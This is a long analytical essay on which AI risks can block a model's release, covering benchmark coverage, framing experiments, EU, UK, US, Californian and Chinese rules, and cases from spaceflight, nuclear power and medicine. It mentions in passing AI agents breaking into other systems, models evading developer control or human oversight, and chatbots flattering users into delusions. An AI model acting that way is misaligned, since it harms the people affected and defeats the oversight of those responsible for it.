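The number of public test questions explains less well which risks companies allow to stop a release. If companies had chosen by that number, bias would have come first. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. The model classed 56,249 questions as being about discriminatory bias, 31 about offensive hacking and 17 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It found none that tested whether a model could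 evade human oversight or copy itself.

These totals need care because one benchmark, BBQ, supplied 96.4% of the bias questions, and the researchers had selected it for its relevance to the Code. Companies also keep many of their weapons tests private, since publishing the questions could help an attacker or let models learn the answers. The count does show that there are plenty of test questions for bias, but there is no agreed failing score.

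BBQ gives a model ambiguous situations and checks whether it relies on stereotypes about nine protected characteristics. A company could run it before every launch, but the score would not show how many job applicants the model would treat unfairly. OpenAI's biology tests don't show how much harm a model would cause either, but the company set thresholds for them. It could set one for bias too, and defend it or revise it later.

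The feedback between thresholds and tests can also fail when one exists without the other. Anthropic set a threshold for automated research before it had a satisfactory test, and OpenAI began testing for sycophancy after a public failure, without publishing a pass mark. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a minority of companies' frameworks cover unlawful discrimination at scale. If the theory is right, those companies' tests for discrimination should improve faster than their competitors' after the threshold takes effect.

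Outside researchers may strengthen the feedback when they organise their work around official lists. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents an index that groups existing safety benchmarks under the four specified systemic risks in the EU's Code. Discrimination is not one of the four, so a bias benchmark must be connected to a listed risk to be included in such an index. Prandi and colleagues made that connection by treating bias and hallucination as components of harmful manipulation, and concluded that 88.2% of the questions covered that risk. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, tested the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Under a different classification, the same questions would have made harmful manipulation one of the worst-covered risks instead of the best-covered.

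### Experiments on how people frame a choice

Counts can show that a label and a lack of testing occur together. In an experiment, researchers can change how people see a choice and then measure what those people do.

Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, asked people to imagine managing a factory in an industry that had agreed to reduce its toxic emissions, which would cost money. Some participants faced a weak penalty for breaking the agreement, and others faced none. Those who faced the penalty cooperated less. They were also more likely to see the choice as a business decision, in which they could weigh a small fine against the cost of compliance, while those who faced no penalty were more likely to see it as an ethical one.

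The result suggests that if a company set a pass mark for its bias test but attached only a minor consequence to failing, such as an extra form, managers might start to treat unfairness as a business matter of little importance. Participants who saw their choice as a business matter did respond to stronger penalties, so a test that could delay a launch should not have this problem.

The experiment also complicates the labelling claim, because the factory managers took their agreement more seriously when they saw it as ethical. The claim could still be true of companies, which may give less authority to the staff who look after ethical duties even if individuals feel more bound by those duties. The participants were making their own choices and did not have to persuade a chief executive.

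Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the suspicion that talk of human extinction draws attention away from present harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, who read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Overall, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

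This is strong evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, at least for public opinion over a short period. It is weaker evidence about companies, because people can worry about two things at once, but an engineer who spends the last week before a launch testing for cyberattacks cannot spend the same week testing for bias. Work on catastrophic risks could still take time from work on other risks, even if people at the company remain just as concerned about them.

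Neither experiment changed only the label of an AI risk and asked participants whether the risk should stop a release. In a direct test, every participant could read about a model that gives wrong advice about medicine doses twice as often to people who write in non-standard English. They would all read that the fault is likely to put 200 people in hospital and that a fix would delay the launch by three weeks. Half would read that the model had failed a fairness review, and half that it had failed a reliability review. They would then choose to release the model, delay it or release it with conditions.

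The researchers would also need to vary which team raised the problem, because "fairness" may suggest a team with little authority, and participants might be reacting to the team instead of the issue. Two labels and two teams would give four versions, including one in which safety engineers report unfairness and one in which ethics staff report unreliability. Participants should also estimate how serious the harm is. If the fairness label made them expect fewer people to end up in hospital, it would be working by changing their view of severity.

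The researchers would need nearly 400 people per label to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share who would delay a release, at the usual 5% significance level. Members of the public would be easy to recruit, but the labelling claim is about people who decide on releases, and there may not be 800 of them. Fewer would be needed if each person judged several cases with randomly assigned labels. A company could also test real decisions by randomly varying the headings on its internal risk reports, provided that a second group reviewed every serious finding without seeing the heading.

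## How governments and regulators divide the risks

Experiments have not yet isolated the effect of a label, but governments have moved AI risks between offices and lists and published their reasons. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, explained in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). "It will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", he wrote, adding that his department was dealing with those elsewhere.

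He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which aims to help the whole economy adopt AI responsibly. Neither tests new models before release. The institute has no legal power to block a release either, but companies give it early access to some models. The split therefore took bias away from the officials best placed to raise it before release.

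Kyle gave Parliament a slightly different account the same day. In the written statement *AI Security Institute*, he said the new name better described what the staff had always done, and that their work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". But the institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the subjects the institute planned to evaluate.

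Kyle's wording is some of the clearest official support for the labelling claim. He described bias as a matter for somebody to decide, and weapons as a subject for scientific evidence. But he also appealed to severity, and the institute did not drop every politically sensitive subject. For example, its researchers took part in the persuasion experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2026.

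The US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told CAISI to make voluntary testing agreements with developers, to check foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour, and to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. That remit does not let CAISI veto a release.

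The US government remained concerned about political slant. When CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, it measured how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. Two months earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality". The order made avoiding political bias a condition of selling language models to the US government, but set no such condition for discrimination against job applicants.

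### How discrimination left the EU's main list

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. The Act defines a *systemic risk* as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The harm may be to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted.

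The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed five risks that every signatory would have to treat as systemic. Four were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation and loss of human oversight. The fifth was large-scale illegal discrimination, for example when many organisations use one model to make important decisions about people. The drafters explained that they had considered how fast a harm could happen, how hard it would be to reverse, and whether a provider could assess it with methods that existed or could reasonably be developed. They evidently thought discrimination met these criteria well enough to include it.

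In the third draft, from March 2025, the drafters moved discrimination to a list of risks "for potential consideration". *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) dates this change to the second draft, but that draft has discrimination on the compulsory list. Nobody had shown in the few months between the drafts that discrimination was less harmful or harder to measure, so neither harm nor difficulty of measurement explains the move well.

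The optional list included both ethical issues and risks that an engineer would recognise as ordinary safety problems. According to *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025), it covered privacy, free expression and sexual images made without consent, along with major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure.

The change mattered for releases because the third draft required providers to define an unacceptable level of risk only for the compulsory risks. The digital rights organisation CDT welcomed that requirement in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), but objected that it would not protect fundamental rights. Benifei, Artigas and colleagues (2025), politicians who had negotiated the AI Act, told the responsible commissioner in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* that voluntary assessment of the other risks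 "was never the intention". Groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the children's rights group 5Rights signed a further letter, CDT's *Civil society’s urgent warning*.

The civil society letter answers three arguments that the drafters had made.

The first was legal. The drafters read the Act as covering only risks that arise from the most advanced capabilities, and even a weak model can discriminate. The negotiators replied that a model's reach can be enough to bring a risk under the Act. The Act's definition mentions reach, but it also requires the risk to be specific to advanced capabilities, so the drafters' reading is at least plausible. CDT had a better reply on the facts, citing research in which larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones did but showed more prejudice against its speakers. If that pattern is general, some discrimination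 increases with capability.

The drafters also thought other laws dealt with these risks better, particularly laws on the finished products that companies build with a model. CDT found gaps in this arrangement. For example, a recruitment firm may have to check its software for bias but be unable to retrain the underlying model. The Digital Services Act's risk-assessment duties apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The drafters' argument weakened in July 2026, when the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, until December 2027. Employers must still obey equality law, but the rules meant to catch biased software before it is sold don't yet apply.

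The last argument was that companies could comply more easily if the Code resembled the safety frameworks many of them already had. This makes it harder to explain companies' gates by law alone. The law did make OpenAI add manipulation to a list, but the Code's drafters had borrowed from the companies' lists, so when a company's gates match the Code, the match may partly reflect the companies' earlier choices.

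Commercial interest also played a part. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that a participant at a workshop on the draft wanted lighter requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation. Torchio and Goodger describe threats by foreign companies not to sign and pressure from the US administration. The industry's complaints varied, however. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, Hugging Face criticised the compulsory list and asked for more attention to immediate concerns.

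### What the final Code requires before a release

The final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), published in July 2025, lists four *specified systemic risks*: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination did not return to this compulsory list, but providers must now draw on a wider, previously optional list when they look for other systemic risks. Its examples include non-discrimination, public mental health, privacy, democratic processes, major accidents and non-consensual intimate images.

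| Step before release | The four specified risks | Risks on the wider list, such as discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | The provider must treat all four as systemic | The provider lists those the model could cause, studies them and decides which are systemic |
| Analyse | It tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm | The same, for any risk it has decided is systemic |
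| Set a limit | It defines measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one the model has not reached | The same, or other criteria if tiers are unsuitable |
| Decide | It may release the model only if it finds the risk acceptable | The same for a systemic risk; no condition for the rest |
| Report | It justifies the decision to the EU's AI Office | It also explains how it searched for systemic risks |

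Discrimination can therefore stop a release under the Code, but only after the provider has classed it as a systemic risk, which means finding that it meets every part of the Act's definition. If thousands of employers use one model to rank job applicants, the risk can plainly spread at scale and probably has a significant impact on the EU market. But a provider that wants to leave discrimination out can point to older, weaker models that also ranked applicants unfairly, and conclude that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. The AI Office would see that reasoning in the provider's report and could dispute it.

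Emotional dependence has a better chance, because people may find it harder to give up a chatbot that is better at conversation. Torchio and Goodger thought the reference to mental health was especially worth enforcing because flattering chatbots had reportedly contributed to delusions and self-harm.

The Code also lets providers decide how much risk is acceptable. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must set their criteria in advance, so they cannot easily adjust them just before a launch. For a specified risk, the criteria must include tiers. Harmful manipulation is a specified risk, but OpenAI's framework has no tiers for it, so the framework appears to fall short of the Code there.

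People who had fought over the third draft disagreed about the final version. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, said in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the text a compromise. It finds that the four specified risks largely match the traditional concerns of AI safety, and that fundamental rights appear only to a limited extent, under manipulation.

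### Enforcement in the EU

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers apply whether or not a company has signed the Code.

The Commission has few people to enforce the EU AI Act. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. In a statement on the final Code (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*), the drafters had asked for 100 staff in the safety unit. They had also asked the Commission to enforce the systemic-risk duties only for risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. If the Commission agrees, its small staff will have another reason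 not to address discrimination.

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates them to 1 September and reports that they went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright. On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other systems, a Commission spokesman warned that "in extreme cases" the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treats events inside AI labs as the first test of the rules. The early pressure has thus concerned security failures and copyright,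 which is not a catastrophic risk but has a clear legal basis and owners with money at stake.

### California's definition of catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, defines a *catastrophic risk* by the size of the harm and by how it happens. The risk must be that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

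- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The second half of the definition excludes more than the first. If a chatbot contributed to 5,000 suicides over a year, the toll would be a hundred times the threshold. The law still wouldn't cover it, because the deaths would not come from a single incident and encouraging someone to despair is not on the list. Discrimination and mass persuasion aren't on the list either, however many people they affect, so severity alone doesn't determine what the law covers. The definition also exempts lawful activity by the federal government and information that people could already find in much the same form elsewhere.

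California's Act requires large developers to publish and follow their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and to publish a report when they release a new model. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the Act doesn't give the state power to veto a release.

Another California law, SB 243, sets a firmer condition for emotional harm. Since January 2026, the operator of a companion chatbot, one designed to meet people's social needs, may not let it talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users at risk to crisis services. This is a kind of deployment gate, although the operator only has to have a procedure, not show that the chatbot is safe. Legislators made emotional harm grounds for keeping a product offline, but in a separate law from the one on catastrophe.

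### Bans on particular uses

The AI Act's strongest provisions concern values. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited several uses of AI. Governments and companies may not use AI for social scoring that leads to people being treated badly without justification or in unrelated contexts. Nobody may build facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. The Act also forbids systems that infer a person's race, political opinions or sexual orientation from their body or face, and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. The maximum fine for violating these bans is 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, more than double the maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

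A provider can release a model with dangerous biological knowledge if its safeguards are good enough, but social scoring is illegal whatever safeguards are in place. Some bans, such as the one on compiling a facial database, also apply without proof that anyone has died or lost money.

The EU AI Act bans inferring emotions at work and in schools for both technical and ethical reasons. Its preamble cites doubts about whether such systems work, which Natasha Crampton also raised at Microsoft, and the unequal power between employers and workers. The Act exempts medical and safety uses, though a system that misreads faces in an office would presumably misread them in a clinic too. Unreliability alone would not justify that exemption, so the concern about power must have been a major reason for limiting the ban to work and schools.

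Article 5 bans particular uses and seldom applies to a general-purpose model, which its developer can sell for thousands of other purposes. A newer ban comes closer to covering such models. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. X first limited image generation to paying customers and later stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

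Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues had already named "nudifying" applications as a danger in March 2025, when they objected to the Code's third draft. The European Commission (2025) lists xAI as a signatory of the Code's safety chapter, which includes non-consensual intimate images in its wider list of risks. Under the chapter, xAI could decide for itself whether that risk was systemic, and the Commission could not yet enforce the underlying duties.

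The EU then amended the AI Act to ban "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The amendment came into force in July 2026, and the European Commission announced that the ban applies from 2 December. The version the European Parliament backed in March exempted systems with effective measures to prevent such images. Such a rule works much like OpenAI's gate for biological weapons, because a developer needs working safeguards before selling a general image generator in the EU.

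These bans are counterexamples to any general claim that issues lose the power to block a product once people see them as ethical. They also suggest that such issues need broad agreement on values and pressure to act quickly. Hardly anyone defends undressing strangers or children, and the scandal had made delay embarrassing for legislators. Live facial recognition by police is much more contested, and there the EU settled for a ban with exceptions.

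### Ethics review in China

China uses the word "ethics" for a procedure that can stop a project. Under its *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)*, which took effect in December 2023, universities, research institutes and companies that do ethically sensitive work in AI must set up a review committee, much as hospitals do for medical experiments. The committee, which has at least seven members, can approve a project, ask for changes or refuse it, and work may not begin without its approval.

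Three kinds of AI project need a second review by outside experts:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

Emotional influence and political persuasion are therefore in the same class as autonomous machines. In August 2025 the industry ministry published draft rules specifically for AI. Under these rules, committees would examine fairness in training data and algorithms, as well as controllability and transparency.

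A Chinese ethics committee formally has more power over a project than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has over a release, but it may be less independent in practice, because the organisation that wants to do the work usually appoints the committee. Public examples of a committee refusing an AI project are hard to find. The committees review research and development, so their approval of a project does not settle whether the public may use the result.

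A separate procedure governs public release. Providers must file generative AI services that could influence public opinion with the internet regulator. A national standards committee's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024) sets tests for them, using a bank of at least 2,000 questions on 31 risks. These range from violations of "core socialist values" to discrimination by ethnicity, sex, age or health. The provider draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.

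China therefore has a numerical pass mark before release that includes discrimination, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lack. Its example shows that people can set a threshold despite disagreeing about values. It also supports the fear that such a test would impose its authors' opinions, because the state settles the disagreement by deciding which political answers count as safe. And because one pass rate covers many risks, if 100 of the 1,000 questions were about discrimination, a model could fail all of them and still pass.

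### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense clashed over two limits on how the military could use Claude. The department, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, mainly because of its values, or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person involved, mainly because of concerns about reliability.

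Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the limits in a public statement on 26 February. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". He wrote that the government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He argued that current AI was "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence and offered to work with the department on making them more reliable.

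A more reliable model could remove Amodei's main objection to autonomous weapons, but it would strengthen his objection to surveillance by making surveillance more effective.

Sean Parnell, the department's spokesman, said it had no interest in either use and pointed out that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal. He objected to a company dictating how the military makes operational decisions. The dispute was therefore more about who had jurisdiction, in Abbott's sense, than about whether Amodei was right on either point. The department did not defer to the developer on the reliability limit as a technical matter. It rejected both limits together, so Anthropic gained no more from the engineering argument than from the moral one.

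Anthropic kept both limits even though it risked losing the contract, which shows that a company can keep a value-based restriction when doing so is expensive. But the limits governed one customer's use of a model that Anthropic had already released, and did not make surveillance a reason to withhold the model from everyone else.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain. OpenAI announced its own agreement with Hegseth's department the same day. It accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard but said the contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

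Anthropic sued in two courts after the department made the designation formal in March. On 26 March, a federal judge in California suspended Trump's order and one version of the designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second version, based on a different law. After those rulings, the department could exclude Anthropic from its contracts, but other agencies could keep using Claude. Neither court had made a final decision.

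## Evidence from spaceflight, nuclear power and medicine

Older industries have fuller records than AI companies of who may stop a risky project and on what grounds. Inquiries have questioned people who were present when decisions were made, and judges have ruled on whether the stated reason for blocking a project was the real one. With several of these cases, we can distinguish between explanations that are hard to tell apart inside AI companies.

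### A technical warning without a number

Calling a concern "engineering" does not by itself give it the power to stop a launch. The space shuttle Challenger flew on 28 January 1986 despite its engineers' concerns about the booster rockets. Morton Thiokol, which built the rockets, used rubber O-rings to seal the joints between their sections. The day before the launch, its engineers learned that the temperature might be about 26°F (−3°C) at lift-off. The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had got past some of them. The engineers recommended against launching below 53°F.

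The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later took evidence about that evening's conference call with NASA. Someone on the call asked Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't, but that he knew the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". After the 53°F flight he had seen jet-black grease between the seals along 110 degrees of one joint's circumference, and much less after a flight at 75°F. But the warm flight had leaked too, so others on the call doubted that temperature explained the difference. George Hardy, a NASA manager, said that he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation, but that he would not launch against it.

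Thiokol therefore had an effective veto as long as it kept to its recommendation. Its managers asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion lasted about thirty. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, said they had to make a management decision and told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Boisjoly and a colleague kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Four managers, including Lund, then approved the launch without polling the engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

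Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its rockets were ready to fly. That evening the company had to prove that they were not ready, and it could not. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that a proof that the joints would fail would have been wrong for most of them, because five held even on Challenger.

The engineers had the data for an estimate, but nobody worked one out that night. In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley analysed the 23 earlier launches, including those with undamaged seals, and estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F was at least 13%. Under the rule derived from inductive risk, a 13% chance justifies a delay if losing the shuttle would be more than about seven times as bad as waiting for a warmer day.

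The case supports the explanation from measurability. Boisjoly's warning was entirely technical, and it failed for much the same reason as the unease of OpenAI's testers about GPT-4o. Labels also mattered, but here "engineering" carried less weight than "management". When Mason called the launch a management decision, he took it out of the engineers' jurisdiction, and Boisjoly himself accepted that managers had the right to decide after hearing him.

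Historians disagree about how far to blame the managers. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall center, recounts the official finding that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that they had not knowingly gambled with lives. In her account, they followed NASA's rules, which required quantitative arguments, and the engineers' case was weak by that standard. Engineers and managers had also seen damaged seals on so many successful flights that they had come to accept the damage, which Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". Requiring numbers usually protects a crew, but here NASA's managers applied the requirement more strictly to the engineers' objection than to the launch.

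In July 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on shuttle launches because of erosion in the booster seals. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived the constraint for six flights in a row, and the senior officials who approved Challenger's launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators found that engineers had again had to prove that a flight was unsafe. They recommended giving control of technical requirements and all waivers to an independent authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule.

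### When "safety" was the wrong word

Under American nuclear law, a state that wanted to stop new reactors had to present its concern as something other than safety. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives the federal government control over radiation hazards. States keep their older powers over electricity, such as deciding whether they need another power station and what customers should pay.

In 1976 California's legislators barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose permanently of the most radioactive waste. Two electricity companies sued. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the moratorium in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983) because the state had given an economic reason for it. The state had argued that without permanent disposal, spent fuel would fill the storage pools, reactors might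 have to shut down, and nobody could predict the cost. The Court added that a moratorium based on safety would have been invalid, because the federal regulator had already concluded that construction could safely continue.

In June 1976, California voters rejected Proposition 15, a similar restriction with a different justification. It would have barred new plants until a permanent means of waste disposal existed, and it cited the threat of harm to the state's land and people. Legislators passed the moratorium as an alternative. Under the Court's reasoning, Proposition 15 would probably have been struck down. The two measures come close to the comparison that the labelling claim needs, because the waste and its dangers were the same under both. But Proposition 15 required California to judge whether a disposal method was safe, while the moratorium left that judgement to the federal government.

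The companies argued that the economic reason was a pretext. The Court declined to investigate, partly because legislators vote for the same law for different reasons, and partly because California could have stopped each plant on economic grounds anyway. Two justices agreed with the result but thought a state should also be free to refuse reactors on safety grounds. Tarlock (1983), a law professor, approved of the outcome but criticised the Court for giving little guidance on where federal control ended.

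Vermont's legislators tried the same route and failed. In 2006 they passed a law under which the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant could not run beyond March 2012 without their approval. According to the 2013 appeal ruling, as published by FindLaw, the chair of a state senate committee learned during hearings that Vermont could not regulate radiation safety and replied, "Okay, let's find another word for safety." Another member said that senators understood the rule and "carefully don't use that word here".

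The appeals court examined the purpose behind the new wording. Vermont said it wanted cheaper and more varied sources of power, but the plant sold its electricity on an open wholesale market and supplied only a third of what the state used. Vermont's utilities could already buy power elsewhere. The judges concluded that the legislators' main purpose was safety and struck down the law. Judge Susan Carney agreed reluctantly, doubting that Congress had intended such a result. Entergy, which owned the plant, closed it anyway at the end of 2014 because it was no longer profitable.

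Courts have not settled how hard to look for a hidden motive. In a 2019 case about Virginia's ban on uranium mining, Justice Neil Gorsuch narrowed the broad reading of the California decision, according to SCOTUSblog, but only two other justices joined his opinion.

The stated reason therefore affected who could block a reactor, as the labelling claim predicts, but "safety" was the weaker reason for a state to give, because safety questions belonged to a federal agency that had already answered them. Giving a different reason helped California, which had a believable economic case, but did not help Vermont once judges compared its stated reason with the facts.

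### Fear of a reactor

The day before its decision in the California case, the Court ruled on a harm similar to some that AI companies leave out of their release criteria. In March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident while the other was shut down for refuelling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept the undamaged reactor closed while it considered whether to allow a restart. A residents' group, People Against Nuclear Energy, argued that a restart would cause severe psychological harm. It said the accident had already left people with anxiety, skin rashes and worsened ulcers, and that fear of another would drive away the doctors, teachers and businesses that local communities depended on.

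The NRC refused to take evidence on these claims. US law requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions, and in 1982 the D.C. Circuit held in *People Against Nuclear Energy v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that psychological harm could be one of those effects. A dissenting judge objected that the group really wanted the NRC to count public opposition to nuclear power, which was a matter for Congress.

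In *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Everyone involved accepted that health includes psychological health, but the Court read the law as covering only harm that follows closely from a change in the physical environment, such as a release of radiation. The residents' distress came from the risk of an accident, and the Court reasoned that a risk has not yet changed anything physical.

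The lower court had thought the seriousness of the harm relevant. The justices replied that a harm of the wrong kind did not require an environmental review however severe it was, because "the gravity of harm does not change its character". In their example, even if strict new hospital rules forced so many hospitals to close that patients died, those deaths would not require a review.

The Court also had practical reasons. Agencies would have had to hire psychiatric experts for work far from their main duties and separate people made ill by a risk from people distressed at losing a political argument, which the Court thought extraordinarily difficult. An AI company could use similar reasoning to justify leaving political slant out of a release test. That reasoning would be less convincing for emotional dependence, because clinicians can examine a chatbot's users and record what has happened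 to them.

Winning would not have given the residents the power to block the restart, because the environmental law requires an agency to study harmful effects but lets it go ahead afterwards. The reactor restarted in October 1985.

### Moral objections presented as missing data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may let a medicine move from prescription to over-the-counter sale if people can use it safely and effectively without a doctor. It cannot refuse on the basis that it disapproves of why people want the medicine. Anyone who opposes a drug on moral grounds therefore has a reason to talk about evidence.

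In April 2003 the maker of Plan B, an emergency contraceptive, asked the FDA to approve it for over-the-counter sale. The FDA's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 in favour. They also voted 27 to 1 that the maker's study of how people used the pill applied to likely buyers in general. The agency's reviewers agreed with them. In May 2004 Steven Galson, the acting director of the FDA's drug centre, refused anyway. He said it was invalid to draw conclusions about younger adolescents from older ones, and he worried that less mature girls might have more unsafe sex if they could buy the pill without a prescription.

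*Food and Drug Administration* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, examined the refusal. Of the 23 such applications the advisers had considered since 1994, this was the only one the FDA turned down after they backed it. The officials who would normally have signed the decision disagreed with it and did not sign. Galson acknowledged that no earlier over-the-counter refusal had relied on adolescents' cognitive development. Staff gave conflicting accounts of whether managers had decided before the reviews were finished. The FDA disputed several of these findings and said that senior managers often take part in controversial decisions.

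The most direct evidence that somebody turned a moral objection into a scientific one is a remark by W. David Hager, an adviser who had voted against the change and written a minority report. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the refusal, quotes him as saying that he had "argued from a scientific perspective, and God took that information" to influence the decision. The remark shows how Hager understood his own part, but it does not establish why Galson refused.

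The FDA approved over-the-counter sales of the morning-after pill to women 18 and over in 2006. In *Tummino v. Torti* in 2009, federal judge Edward Korman found that the agency had given way to political pressure, and he ordered it to include 17-year-olds. By December 2011 the FDA was ready to approve a one-pill version for all ages. Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary in a new administration of the other party, overruled it. She said the maker's studies did not cover all the ages at which girls could become pregnant, and noted that about a tenth of girls have their first period by about age 11.

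In April 2013, in *Tummino v. Hamburg*, Korman went through Secretary Sebelius's reasons sentence by sentence. Sebelius had refused the application for lacking data that the FDA had waived when it told the maker that its studies did not need a minimum number of girls aged 11 to 13. A senior FDA official had already answered her point about maturity, writing that it bore on whether a girl should have sex, not on whether she could follow the instructions on the packet.

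Korman also considered how many people the missing data concerned. Fewer than 200,000 American girls aged 11 could become pregnant, and fewer than 3% of girls under 13 were sexually active. If that rate held for the 11-year-olds who could become pregnant, fewer than 6,000 of them would be sexually active. About 12% of Americans over 16 had trouble reading documents such as prescription labels, yet the FDA had never kept a drug behind the counter for that reason. A 12-year-old could already buy a lethal dose of the painkiller acetaminophen for about $11.

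Korman ordered the FDA to remove the restrictions. A month later, he restated his view that the Secretary's action had been "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent" (Korman, 2013). The government dropped its appeal in June, and the FDA approved the one-pill version for all ages, ten years after the first application.

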